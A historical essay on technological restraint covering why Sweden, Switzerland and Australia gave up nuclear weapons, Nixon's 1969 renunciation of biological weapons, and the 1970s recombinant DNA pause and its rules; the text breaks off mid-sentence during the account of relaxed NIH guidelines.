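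The opponents made better use of the time. In 1958, 21 writers, academics and church leaders signed a petition that grew into a national campaign. The campaign barred communists from speaking for it so that critics could not use them to discredit it. Trade unions, churches and temperance groups also came out against the bomb. Support for Swedish nuclear weapons fell from 40 percent in 1957 to 17 percent in 1965, while opposition rose from 36 to 69 percent. The campaign probably contributed to this shift, but the polls can't separate its influence from that of the government, which by then was promoting disarmament at the United Nations. Erlander had begun to have doubts in 1957, and in 1961 he told Undén that the bomb would make Sweden more vulnerable.

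### The military's doubts and America's cheap uranium

Meanwhile, the Swedish army and navy expected the air force to get most of the nuclear money, and the air force worried about losing a new fighter aircraft. The Kennedy administration was also moving away from massive nuclear retaliation, and Swedish planners rethought their own strategy. In 1965 the commander-in-chief called the matter political and asked only for research funds. Cole points to a wider conflict over money, since Sweden could not afford a welfare state, strong conventional forces and nuclear weapons together.

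American policy made a Swedish bomb even more expensive. At the end of the 1950s the United States cut the price of enriched uranium, the fuel for light-water reactors, which use ordinary water. This made them the cheaper way to generate electricity, so Sweden's civilian programme switched to them. But weapons-grade material is harder to get from their spent fuel, and buyers of the uranium had to promise not to use it for weapons. A bomb would therefore have needed its own reactor, with no electricity programme to share the cost.

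Cheaper fuel undercut the Swedish plan, whatever the motive for the price cut. Jonter left the question of motive open in 2001, but in 2019 he described the cut as a deliberate measure against proliferation. A Swedish scientist, Jan Rydberg, raised that suspicion in January 1963 with Glenn Seaborg, who headed the US Atomic Energy Commission. Seaborg denied any political motive and then asked whether Sweden was planning a bomb.

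The United States also let Sweden buy and manufacture American missile systems, which gave Washington more leverage. By 1960 it firmly opposed a Swedish bomb. A National Security Council paper from that year included the position that the United States should be prepared to help Sweden against a Soviet attack, as part of a NATO or UN response. Jonter found no evidence that anyone told the Swedish government about this, but Swedish commanders seem to have concluded that American nuclear weapons now protected them, which made their own easier to give up. Bergenäs notes that some analysts suggest an actual deal, but the archival evidence supports only the weaker claim that officers relied on American protection without being promised it.

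For the 1966 budget, FOA requested a small sum, 6 million kronor, for work that would have shortened the path to a bomb. The government granted 3 million and told FOA to spend it on other defence research. Parliament agreed, which in practice ended the plans. Two years later a defence bill stated that nuclear weapons were not in Sweden's interest, but left room to reconsider if they became normal equipment for small countries. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 19 August 1968 and ratified it in January 1970. The treaty made the earlier budget decision a binding commitment after the programme had already ended.

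### Switzerland and Australia

Switzerland shows that voters do not always favour restraint. The government declared in 1958 that it would explore nuclear arms, according to Benno Zogg's chapter in Lottaz and Iwama's *Neutral Europe and the Creation of the Nonproliferation Regime*. In 1962 two-thirds of voters rejected a ban on them, and in 1963 a similar majority rejected a requirement to hold a referendum before the country acquired any. Only men could vote, and organised women led the opposition in Sweden, so a wider electorate might have voted differently, though this cannot be tested.

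A scandal over aircraft undid the Swiss plans. Parliament had approved 828 million francs for 100 Mirage jets, which were also meant to carry any future Swiss bomb. In 1964 the government asked for another 576 million. Parliament cut the order to 57 jets, several senior defence officials lost their jobs, and the defence minister later resigned. After that, few legislators would trust the ministry with a nuclear project. Foreign suppliers also tightened their terms, and in 1965 Canada and France insisted on assurances that uranium would be used only for civilian purposes. By the late 1960s Swiss industry and the energy ministry supported the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they feared losing access to nuclear fuel. Switzerland signed it in 1969 but ratified it only in 1977, and the last official nuclear working groups continued until 1988.

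Australia at first tried to buy nuclear weapons from an ally, Britain. In 1956 its senior defence committee recommended asking Britain for low-yield weapons. Walsh (1997), in *Surprise Down Under*, found that several British ministries liked the idea, partly because Australia might then buy British bombers. But Britain needed American consent to pass on American nuclear information, and the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, did not want to alarm Congress while it was loosening the law on sharing such information. The Australian prime minister, Robert Menzies, also had doubts and raised the subject gently. When he tried again in 1961, Macmillan put him off by mentioning the American law.

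China's first nuclear test in 1964 led some Australians to favour a national bomb. The government instead tried to tie the United States more closely to Australia's defence, as a substitute for a bomb. It sent troops to Vietnam and accepted American communications and early-warning bases. The bases probably put Australia on the Soviet target list.

John Gorton, who became prime minister after Harold Holt died in December 1967, trusted that protection less. His officials estimated that a reactor programme able to supply plutonium for 30 bombs a year would cost 144 million Australian dollars. Gorton promoted a power station at Jervis Bay that could also have served a weapons programme, though he admitted this only in 1999. Because he presented the reactor as an economic project, experts judged the bids on technical and economic grounds, and the design best suited to making bombs did badly.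 Gorton lost office in March 1971, and his successor cancelled the station.

Australia signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in February 1970, but its cabinet specified that signing did not commit the country to ratify, according to the decision quoted in *Submission from Corkery to McMahon*. A new government ratified the treaty in 1973. Hymans, writing in *The Nonproliferation Review* in 2000, argues that American pressure had little to do with the signature. President Nixon declined to press Prime Minister Gorton even when Australian supporters of the treaty privately asked him to.

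### The democracies that went ahead

Britain, France, Israel and India kept their weapons programmes. Britain decided to build a bomb in 1947, after American law had cut it off from the wartime project it had helped to start. French leaders doubted that the United States would risk its own cities to defend France, and the Suez crisis of 1956, when Washington forced France and Britain to abandon an invasion of Egypt, strengthened the case for a French bomb. Israel, surrounded by hostile states and without a formal security guarantee, built its weapons with French help and has never acknowledged them. India lost a border war to China in 1962, saw China test a bomb two years later and failed to get a security guarantee it considered adequate.

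| Country | Formal American alliance when it decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | No | Signed the treaty 1968, ratified 1970 |
| Switzerland | No | Signed 1969, ratified 1977 |
| Australia | Yes, from 1951 | Signed 1970, ratified 1973 |
| Britain | No, NATO came in 1949 | First test 1952 |
| France | Yes, from 1949 | First test 1960 |
| Israel | No | Weapons by the late 1960s, never acknowledged |
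| India | No | First test 1974 |

Across these seven countries, a formal alliance was a poor predictor of whether a country would build the bomb. France had one and built the bomb, while Sweden and Switzerland stopped without one. But the table leaves out allies that never started a programme, and a security guarantee may have its largest effect on them. Denmark, for example, joined NATO in 1949, relied on American deterrence and never considered a bomb of its own, according to *Nuclear arms control, non-proliferation and disarmament in the Nordic region* (Brodén, Jonter and colleagues, 2025).

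Secrecy may explain some of the difference. A handful of British ministers made the 1947 decision without telling parliament, and Israel's government never held an open debate. Jonter argues that the more open a country is, the more time opponents have to organise during the long process of building a bomb. Sweden fits this argument well, but Switzerland doesn't, because its open debate produced two majorities for keeping the option.

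### How American policy worked

The United States tried to reduce other countries' need for a bomb and to increase the drawbacks of getting one. Alliances reduced the need by giving countries security without a bomb of their own.

Controls on fuel and technology made nuclear weapons programmes harder to pursue, though the early controls partly backfired. The McMahon Act of 1946 banned uranium exports. Switzerland responded by looking for its own ore, and Sweden chose heavy-water reactors, which were better suited to making bombs. From 1953 the United States offered civilian nuclear technology through its Atoms for Peace programme, and it later sold cheap fuel with conditions attached. In Sweden, conditional supply worked better than refusal because it gave the electricity industry a reason to prefer reactors less suited to making bombs.

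The United States could also threaten to withdraw its protection. In 1975 and 1976 it warned South Korea, then a dictatorship, that buying a French reprocessing plant would endanger the alliance, and South Korea gave up the purchase. Such a threat works only on a country that values the protection, and carrying it out gives that country more reason to want a bomb.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with a different worry, that a country might hold back while its neighbours did not. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had all exploded a device before 1967. They promise not to pass weapons to others. The other members promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Australian diplomats wanted to sign partly to restrain Indonesia, and Switzerland would support the treaty only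 if enough other countries joined.

Sweden thought the proposed Non-Proliferation Treaty was too one-sided. Its chief negotiator, Alva Myrdal, wanted the nuclear powers to end all tests and stop making material for bombs as part of the deal. She and the foreign minister warned that Sweden might otherwise build weapons itself, and its unfinished programme made the threat believable. Sweden got much less than it wanted. Article VI only commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. Sweden, West Germany and Italy also insisted on a clause, like the one in the test ban treaty, that let members withdraw with three months' notice, which made the treaty easier to sign but also easier to leave.

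### What the statistics show

*The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (Singh and Way, 2004) studied 154 countries from 1945 to 2000. It used hazard models to estimate how factors such as rivalries and alliances changed the chance that a country would start exploring nuclear weapons, start pursuing them or acquire them in a given year. Security threats made proliferation more likely and a great-power alliance made it less likely, but democracy made no clear difference. *Making It Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2014) compared types of dictatorship and found that regimes dominated by one leader were substantially more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This evidence suggests that democracies are less likely to seek nuclear weapons than personal dictatorships are, but not clearly less likely than governments in general.

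Neither study focuses on why countries stop. Mattiacci and Jones (2016), in *(Nuclear) Change of Plans*, included that step by using a multistate model. The model places each country in one state at a time, such as having no programme, pursuing a weapon or possessing one, and estimates the chance of each move separately, including moves backwards. They found that countries with nuclear latency, the technical means to build a bomb, were more likely to pursue and acquire one, but also more likely to abandon a programme. They argue that these countries risk less by stopping because they can restart more easily.

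Sweden fits this closely. It postponed a final decision while retaining its experts and keeping its options open, and Cole describes its eventual renunciation as more of a moratorium than a permanent ban. The same study found that the nonproliferation regime discourages countries from starting programmes but makes those that already have programmes less likely to give them up, possibly because only determined governments start a programme when the rules are against them. All these results rest on few events, because few countries have tried to build a nuclear bomb.

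### Which explanation carries most weight

Norms came later than the other causes. Sweden had dropped its plans by 1966 and Switzerland's were failing by 1965, before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed. Jonter's *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (2010) lists international disapproval among several causes, which suggests that it may have helped domestic opponents. It probably did more to keep countries from restarting their programmes. Alliances explain Denmark's decision well, Australia's partly and Switzerland's hardly at all.

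Cost explains the most cases, if it includes what a bomb would have displaced. Swedish officers stood to lose a fighter aircraft, and Swiss industry stood to lose imported fuel. But France and Britain built the bomb despite its high cost, so cost seems to be decisive only where the perceived danger is moderate. Domestic politics then determined whether governments had time to weigh the costs. Jonter finds it hard to imagine the Swedish reversal without Erlander, who contributed mainly by delaying the decision, so that he never had to refuse the bomb while the armed forces and a plurality of the public wanted it.

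### When the guarantee weakens

A country that gave up nuclear weapons because an ally protects it can reconsider when that protection looks doubtful. Brodén and colleagues wrote in 2025 that European leaders were reassessing American security guarantees under President Trump. That March, President Emmanuel Macron offered to discuss extending the protection of French nuclear weapons to other European countries. Friedrich Merz, soon to be German chancellor, wanted to discuss this with France and Britain, and Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said his country should consider options involving nuclear weapons. In July, Britain and France declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces. Most of this debate was about finding a second protector rather than building new national arsenals.

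America's East Asian allies have no neighbour that could protect them with nuclear weapons, as France might protect other European countries, so debate there turns more quickly to building their own bomb. Polls have repeatedly found that about 70 percent of South Koreans favour doing so. Their government instead obtained closer consultation with Washington on nuclear planning in 2023 and reaffirmed its commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In December 2025 an official in the Japanese prime minister's office told reporters that Japan should have nuclear weapons, and the government then restated its policy against them.

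Sweden joined NATO in March 2024, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It now has a formal promise of the protection that Swedish officers had only assumed in the 1960s. Within a year of Sweden joining, its new allies were debating how far they could rely on that promise.

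## 1969 to 1975: the United States renounces biological weapons

In 1969 the United States renounced biological weapons, which spread disease among people, animals or crops. Unlike Sweden, Switzerland and Australia, which gave up a weapon they had never built, the United States had already tested and stockpiled the weapons it gave up. The Army developed them at Fort Detrick in Maryland and had a production plant at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, and its stocks included 220 pounds of anthrax. According to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, President Richard Nixon ended the programme just as 25 years of work were producing results.

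### Dead sheep and a request from the Pentagon

In March 1968, thousands of sheep died near Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah, shortly after a nerve gas test there. *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni 2014) lists the incident among the scandals of the period, along with the use of riot control agents in Vietnam and the dumping of chemical munitions at sea.

The sheep deaths were a focusing event and may help explain why the government reviewed its policy. But they can't explain why Nixon renounced biological weapons in particular, because nerve gas is a chemical weapon, and he kept chemical weapons. According to the minutes, nobody mentioned the sheep at the National Security Council meeting that decided the policy.

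On 30 April 1969 the secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, asked for a study of chemical and biological weapons because he expected criticism of both programmes to grow (Wampler 2001, *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*). Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered the study on 28 May. The Defense Department submitted its contribution late, and Kissinger extended the deadline to October (State Department, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*). Meanwhile, the US ambassador to the United Nations warned that his delegation would be in trouble without a settled policy.

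### Everyone but the Joint Chiefs

The study gave Nixon four options for biological weapons. He could keep all the weapons, keep only those meant to incapacitate, limit the programme to research on both attack and defence, or limit it to defensive research alone. By late October, every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured the last option, according to a summary by the National Security Council staff.

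The president's science advisers had gone further by recommending that the United States also destroy its stocks. Lee DuBridge, who headed Nixon's science office, endorsed their view and urged Kissinger to publicise any renunciation widely, because earlier policy had left the public sceptical. Ronald Spiers at the State Department advised the secretary of state to support Laird.

General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued for keeping the weapons when the council met on 18 November. He said that the agents and delivery systems cost only $7 million a year, that Pine Bluff could start production within 30 days but reopening it after a closure would take two to three years, and that nobody could verify what an enemy had. Yet he also said that the United States would have to answer a biological attack with massive conventional or nuclear force, which left little use for the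 biological stockpile. Later in the meeting he conceded that the Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and said they wanted at least a small defensive research programme.

Laird mainly wanted to save the chemical programme, as he considered chemical weapons necessary for deterrence. He told Kissinger that nobody could support biological warfare, and complained the next day that people who opposed it went on to oppose chemical warfare too. Nixon accepted the distinction between the two, and the first point of his directive, in the National Security Council text, abolished the combined term "chemical and biological warfare".

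The armed forces therefore kept the weapons they valued more, much as they had kept underground testing in 1963. But this time the president didn't need a Senate vote, so the Joint Chiefs had much less bargaining power than when they won their safeguards.

### Why the weapons were easy to give up

Lethal biological weapons were mainly useful for killing large numbers of civilians, and nuclear weapons could already do that. The council's staff concluded that biological weapons would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war. They were also poorly suited to retaliation. DuBridge estimated that a disease might take two weeks to appear and that a response would take another two. The weapons' effects were hard to predict or confine to a target. The agents also decayed, so the Army had to keep replacing them. Replacing 16 tons of wheat rust, a crop disease, cost $800,000 a year.

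Incapacitating agents seemed more humane, but the staff saw a use for them only in a first strike against an unprepared enemy that could not escalate. Kissinger doubted that they were humane, saying that those the United States had were "lethal to anyone without two nurses".

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, also argued for stopping because biological weapons were cheap. In 1963, while he was working for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a colonel at Fort Detrick showed him a building where the Army made anthrax spores and explained that they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson reasoned that the United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not, so it had an interest in keeping weapons of mass destruction expensive. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he compares developing a cheap weapon of this kind to making hydrogen bombs available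 for a dollar each.

Officials knew the facts behind Meselson's argument that biological weapons would help weaker states. The staff summary called the agents relatively inexpensive and said that virtually any industrial nation could make them. But the options paper that Kissinger gave Nixon relied on arguments about nuclear deterrence, the weapons' uncertain effects and the danger of escalation, and did not mention the advantage to weaker states. Meselson's argument is a strong reason for the decision, but the documents don't establish that Nixon acted on it.

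It also seems to conflict with the claim that the weapons were unreliable, since an unreliable weapon would be of little use to a weak state. In an email exchange with Meselson, *nixon decision of 1969*, Hoffman (2010) describes Army reports suggesting that field tests had gone much better than Nixon's public statement implied. Those reports may be too favourable, because their author had worked on the programme, some of the casualty estimates contained large errors, and Meselson had heard second-hand that a general considered the reports inaccurate. One of the science advisers said that the advisers had seen the test results, but it is unclear whether Nixon had.

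The two arguments are compatible if a weapon's usefulness depends on what else a country has. Biological weapons could be too slow and erratic for a nuclear power and still attract a government with nothing better. The United States could rely instead on nuclear weapons it had already paid for. Those were also a catastrophic technology, so the decision removed one danger but left the country as dependent on them as before. Wheeler warned that responding to a biological attack with nuclear weapons risked a wider nuclear war.

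### Meselson's part

Meselson knew Kissinger well from Harvard. He recalls running into him at Boston's airport after Nixon's election, where Kissinger asked what to do about "your thing". Meselson offered to write some papers. He also gave Kissinger *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space, and says Kissinger passed it to Nixon, who was impressed. The Meselson Archive lists a note of 23 June 1969 in which Kissinger thanked him for the book, but the note does not confirm that Nixon read it.

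In July 1969 Meselson co-chaired a private meeting of 29 scientists, lawyers and disarmament experts in Massachusetts. Slater (1969) wrote to Kissinger on the group's behalf that biological weapons added nothing to the nuclear deterrent, although a limited stock of chemical weapons in Europe might be reasonable. A former ambassador to the United Nations had suggested that the United States renounce biological weapons unilaterally and reserve the right to answer a biological attack by other means. Nixon's policy four months later was very similar. Michael Guhin of Kissinger's staff took part in the meeting and later assembled the papers for the president's decision.

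Even so, Meselson was arguing for a policy that most of the government already favoured. Laird had requested the review, and his department, the State Department and the science advisers all reached the same conclusion. On the evening of the announcement, Meselson telephoned Kissinger to ask whether his paper had been useful. According to a White House record that survives alongside Slater's letter, Kissinger said yes, because it showed people inside and outside the government working together.

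Meselson probably made more difference to the decision on toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Officials disagreed about whether toxins counted as biological or chemical weapons. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep all of them, Laird wanted to keep the option of making them by chemical synthesis, and the State Department wanted to renounce them. Kissinger recommended Laird's position, but in February 1970 Nixon renounced toxins however they were made. Meselson had written a paper arguing for this, and says Kissinger told him that its section on the president's credibility was the only part that mattered to Nixon. This account is secondhand, and Meselson gave it more than fifty years later. But Nixon did reject Kissinger's recommendation, which makes some outside influence more plausible.

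### Seven months for the decision, more than five years for the treaty

Nixon announced the decision on 25 November 1969, just under seven months after Laird's request. The Office of the Historian calls it unilateral. The president can stop a weapons programme without a new law or anyone else's agreement. Nixon told congressional leaders only on the morning of the announcement, and he had predicted that the Armed Services Committee would oppose the decision. Kissinger told Meselson that working quietly had made it hard for opponents to organise.

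Congress still had some influence. A law approved on 19 November restricted the transport, open-air testing, procurement and disposal of chemical and biological agents, according to the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Annual Review of United States Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970). Laird warned at the council meeting that the country was close to losing its chemical capability, and he wanted a plan for handling Congress. The threat of further restrictions gave the Pentagon a reason to abandon the biological programme, which it could not defend.

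A later president can reverse a presidential order, and officials may not carry it out fully. The Army destroyed its stocks over the next three years, but in 1975 Senate investigators found that the Central Intelligence Agency had secretly kept a small collection of agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax.

The Biological Weapons Convention made the policy a legal commitment and extended it to other countries. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. Britain had presented a draft in August 1969, and governments signed the final text in April 1972. Nixon sent it to the Senate that August (Byron, 2012, *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy*), but the Senate did not approve it until December 1974. The convention was delayed while senators and the White House argued over whether the older Geneva Protocol covered tear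 gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam. It took effect on 26 March 1975, five years and seven months after the British draft.

### A treaty without inspectors

The convention does not provide for inspections. American officials knew this from the start, and Kissinger's options paper noted that the British draft relied on investigating complaints after the fact. They could accept such a treaty because the United States had already given up the weapons and would sacrifice nothing more by joining.

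The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, at about the time recombinant DNA was making new kinds of agents conceivable. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

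The main objection to treating 1969 as a model is that American restraint did not bind the Soviet Union, and neither did the treaty that followed. A government that renounces a weapon without inspections has no good way to prove that it has done so, and the Soviets may not have believed that the Americans had ever stopped. According to Wampler, their suspicions drew on past statements by American officers and on a defensive programme that still allowed some study of offensive uses. The discovery of the agency's hidden stock probably deepened those suspicions.

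Nixon had promised that intelligence agencies would watch for cheating. The first annual review of the new policy found American intelligence on the Soviet and Chinese programmes inadequate. The Pentagon was also planning to cut biological research from about $20 million a year to $10 million, although defensive research was the main protection left against a country that cheated.

Later attempts to add inspections failed, most recently in 2001, when the George W. Bush administration rejected a draft agreement. The administration doubted that inspectors could detect cheating and worried that inspections would expose defensive research and companies' secrets. Meselson puts much of the blame on the American drug industry's trade association, which assumed that factory visits would harm its members. He says the head of Merck, a large drug company, later told him that the firm would have welcomed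 the visits. By contrast, the chemical industry helped design inspections for the treaty on chemical weapons.

### Whether renunciation paid anyway

Defenders of the decision reply that it was right whatever the Soviet Union did. If Moscow complied, the United States had lost nothing it needed. If Moscow cheated and attacked, the United States would have responded with conventional or nuclear weapons anyway, as Wheeler himself had told the council. A secret attack might have looked like a natural outbreak, leaving nobody to retaliate against. The staff summary concluded that the only protection was public health work and perhaps better warning devices.

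Keeping the programme probably would not have restrained the Soviet Union either, since the Soviets had run their own since the 1920s, including throughout the American programme. The weak intelligence and the smaller research budget were failings, but Nixon could have corrected both without making weapons. The known victims of the Sverdlovsk accident were Soviet citizens, which suggests that a country without such a programme also spares its own people some danger.

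It is harder to judge how far the decision discouraged other countries. The convention now has 188 parties, and *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) reports no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent in the convention's first 50 years. But such attacks were also rare before 1975. The main exception was Japan's attacks in China during the Second World War. Fear of retaliation may also explain some of the restraint since 1975.

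The reply works only for a weapon that a country does not need for retaliating against attacks of the same kind. The Joint Chiefs thought the United States did need nerve gas for this, because without it, American troops under Soviet gas attack in Europe would have to fight in masks and heavy clothing while Soviet troops did not. Nixon kept the chemical stockpile for that reason. The United States gave up its offensive chemical programme about two decades later, when a global treaty with inspections was in prospect.

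## 1973 to 1983: the pause on recombinant DNA research and the rules that followed

President Nixon could end the American biological weapons programme by order because the government ran it, but university scientists did the first recombinant DNA research. Some of them asked for limits before the research had harmed anyone.

Scientists make recombinant DNA with restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA at particular points. One of them, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces of DNA cut with it will join, whatever species they came from. A scientist can attach a gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA found in bacteria, and put the plasmid into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The bacteria copy the foreign gene as they multiply and may also make the protein it codes for. In 1969 Peter Lobban, a graduate student at Stanford, proposed using bacteria this way to make human hormones.

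### A monkey virus in a gut bacterium

Concern about recombinant DNA research began in the Stanford laboratory of Paul Berg, a biochemist studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Janet Mertz, a graduate student there, planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli* to produce copies for research. In June 1971 she described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. The instructor, Robert Pollack, warned that *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, might spread a cancer-causing gene through the population. He contacted Berg to insist that the work stop (Yi 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Mertz gave up the project, and that autumn Berg postponed the experiment.

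Many people had already been exposed to SV40, because it had contaminated some early polio vaccine. In January 1973 about 100 scientists reviewed the evidence on tumour viruses at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and found no sign of unusual cancer rates among several million people who had received the vaccine. The published proceedings did not mention recombinant DNA, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) during the later controversy, so this is partly an insider's account.

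Five months later, at the Gordon Conference in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, described joining two plasmids that each made bacteria resistant to a different antibiotic. Someone in the audience exclaimed that it was now possible to combine any DNA. Attendees voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences on the last morning, after about half an hour of discussion. That summer John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford to put toad DNA into *E. coli*. Yi argues that this experiment increased both fear of the technique and hope of profiting from it.

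### From the Berg letter to Asilomar

The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee, and seven scientists met in April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. The resulting letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists to defer experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and experiments that would link the DNA of animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. It also asked the NIH to write guidelines and called for an international meeting early the next year, so the pause had a likely end from the start. Boyer and Cohen, who had done much to develop the method, were among the 11 signers.

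About 150 scientists, most of them American, met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg chose the final guest list. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they filed no stories until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, a virologist on the organising committee, told the participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

The participants struggled to agree. When a panel on plasmids proposed detailed restrictions, James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, called for an end to the pause without them. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg worried that the proposals would become fixed in law. Sydney Brenner, from Cambridge in England, asked whether anyone really believed that the work carried no hazard. He also promoted biological containment, the use of bacteria, viruses and plasmids too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

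On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained negligence and strict liability, and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up setting the rules. Fredrickson writes that this strengthened the scientists' resolve to finish the job themselves. The organisers spent the night writing a statement. Near noon the next day all but four or five participants voted for it. Cohen opposed it and complained of having to vote without seeing the final wording.

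The NIH's new advisory committee met the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The first restriction could therefore date from February 1975, 16 months earlier than June 1976. But the published *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) only urged scientists to use it as a guide until national bodies had written their own codes, so June 1976 is the safer date for a binding rule.

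### How the rules matched containment to risk

The Asilomar statement's main principle was that containment should match the estimated risk. It set four levels of containment, and the NIH guidelines used a similar scale for laboratories, from P1 to P4.

| Asilomar level | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
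| Low | Joining DNA from harmless species that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting random fragments of mammal DNA into bacteria | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure that keeps air flowing inwards, weakened bacteria |
| High | The riskier experiments with disease-causing organisms | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

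Suppose a biologist in 1975 wanted to find a particular monkey gene by putting random fragments of the animal's DNA into *E. coli*. The work belonged in a moderate-risk laboratory because the DNA of warm-blooded animals might contain hidden viruses able to infect people. The biologist also had to use bacteria and plasmids shown to grow poorly outside the laboratory. After isolating and purifying the gene and finding that it had a known, harmless function, the biologist could move to a low-risk laboratory and use ordinary plasmids. With toad DNA, low-risk containment would normally have been enough throughout, as long as the biologist used the safest bacteria and plasmids available.

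The statement put some experiments off altogether, including copying toxin genes or the DNA of highly dangerous microbes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

These classifications were largely guesswork. Berg and colleagues admitted that early risk estimates would be difficult and intuitive, and proposed starting with strict standards and changing them as knowledge improved. The NIH's 1976 guidelines set stricter conditions for research than the Asilomar recommendations, according to a notice in the *Federal Register*, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*.

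### The city council hearings in Cambridge

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In February 1976 it placed a notice of a public meeting in the classified section of a local newspaper. The notice described a renovation of space for biological research and did not mention recombinant DNA. Few people came to the meeting. Some Harvard biologists objected to the plan, and in June an article about their dispute reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci.

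Mayor Vellucci enjoyed fighting the university and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking, but his questions about recombinant DNA were reasonable. He asked why such a laboratory belonged in one of the country's most densely populated cities, and what would go down its drains. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) argues that the hearings turned a matter of national research policy into one of local public health, over which cities had broad legal powers.

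That summer the council imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a review board whose members included clerical workers, doctors, neighbourhood leaders and a former mayor. In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with additions such as health monitoring for laboratory workers. The council wrote these recommendations into law, banned P4 work and set up a city committee to oversee the universities' own safety committees. Baltimore complained to the provost of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that the law prohibited experiments the NIH allowed. Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere until their own was ready.

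Leber (2025), in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, considers Cambridge's reputation as a model of public participation partly a myth, which historians, journalists, activists and Vellucci helped to create. The city's rules were less radical than the hearings, since they mostly gave local legal force to what the NIH already required. But they applied to everyone in Cambridge, including companies with no federal funding.

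### Why Congress passed no law

Members of Congress proposed measures ranging from a complete moratorium to licences for researchers and laboratories. Four committees held extensive hearings in 1977. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that a Senate bill, S. 1217, and a House bill, H.R. 11192, got through committee but never reached the floor. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes this to divisions in Congress. Some members wanted tough penalties, while others trusted scientists to regulate themselves or preferred to leave the matter to local governments.

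Scientific leaders worked to prevent a law. Fredrickson feared that research would face conflicting local rules or an inflexible national law, and he became the main negotiator among the groups involved. Critics complained that the National Academy of Sciences, which had sponsored the Berg letter, now opposed a larger public role in setting the rules. Federal agencies also weakened the case for legislation by agreeing to require all recombinant DNA research they funded to follow the NIH guidelines.

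Foreign competition gave opponents of strict rules another argument. In December 1977 John Tooze of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading scientists, told an NIH hearing that the American rules were too strict. *The New York Times* reported that Europeans were already doing studies that the United States still barred.

Johnson reports that most private companies chose to follow the guidelines, although without a law nobody could punish those that did not. In 1980 a senator introduced a much weaker bill that would only have required people not covered by the guidelines to notify the government of their work, but Congress did not act on it either.

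Commercial competition put pressure on even university scientists to break the rules or avoid the delays they caused. Yi notes that scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules while racing to clone the insulin gene. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist who helped found the company Biogen, expected delays in Cambridge, Massachusetts, so he did some gene-cloning work at Porton Down, Britain's biological warfare laboratory.

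### Why the rules were relaxed

The main scientific reason for relaxing the rules was new evidence about *E. coli* K-12, the weakened laboratory strain used in about 80 percent of studies. In 1977 scientists at a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, dismissed the idea that it could easily turn into a dangerous gut microbe. In January 1978 American and European virologists met at Ascot, England, and concluded that copying viral DNA in bacteria was no more dangerous than handling the virus itself, and usually less so.

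EMBO also organised experiments to test whether recombinant molecules containing DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus, could infect mouse cells. None was as infective as ordinary polyoma DNA, and most were much less so. These results came after the first relaxation of the rules, so they supported a change already under way.

The NIH loosened its rules in several steps:

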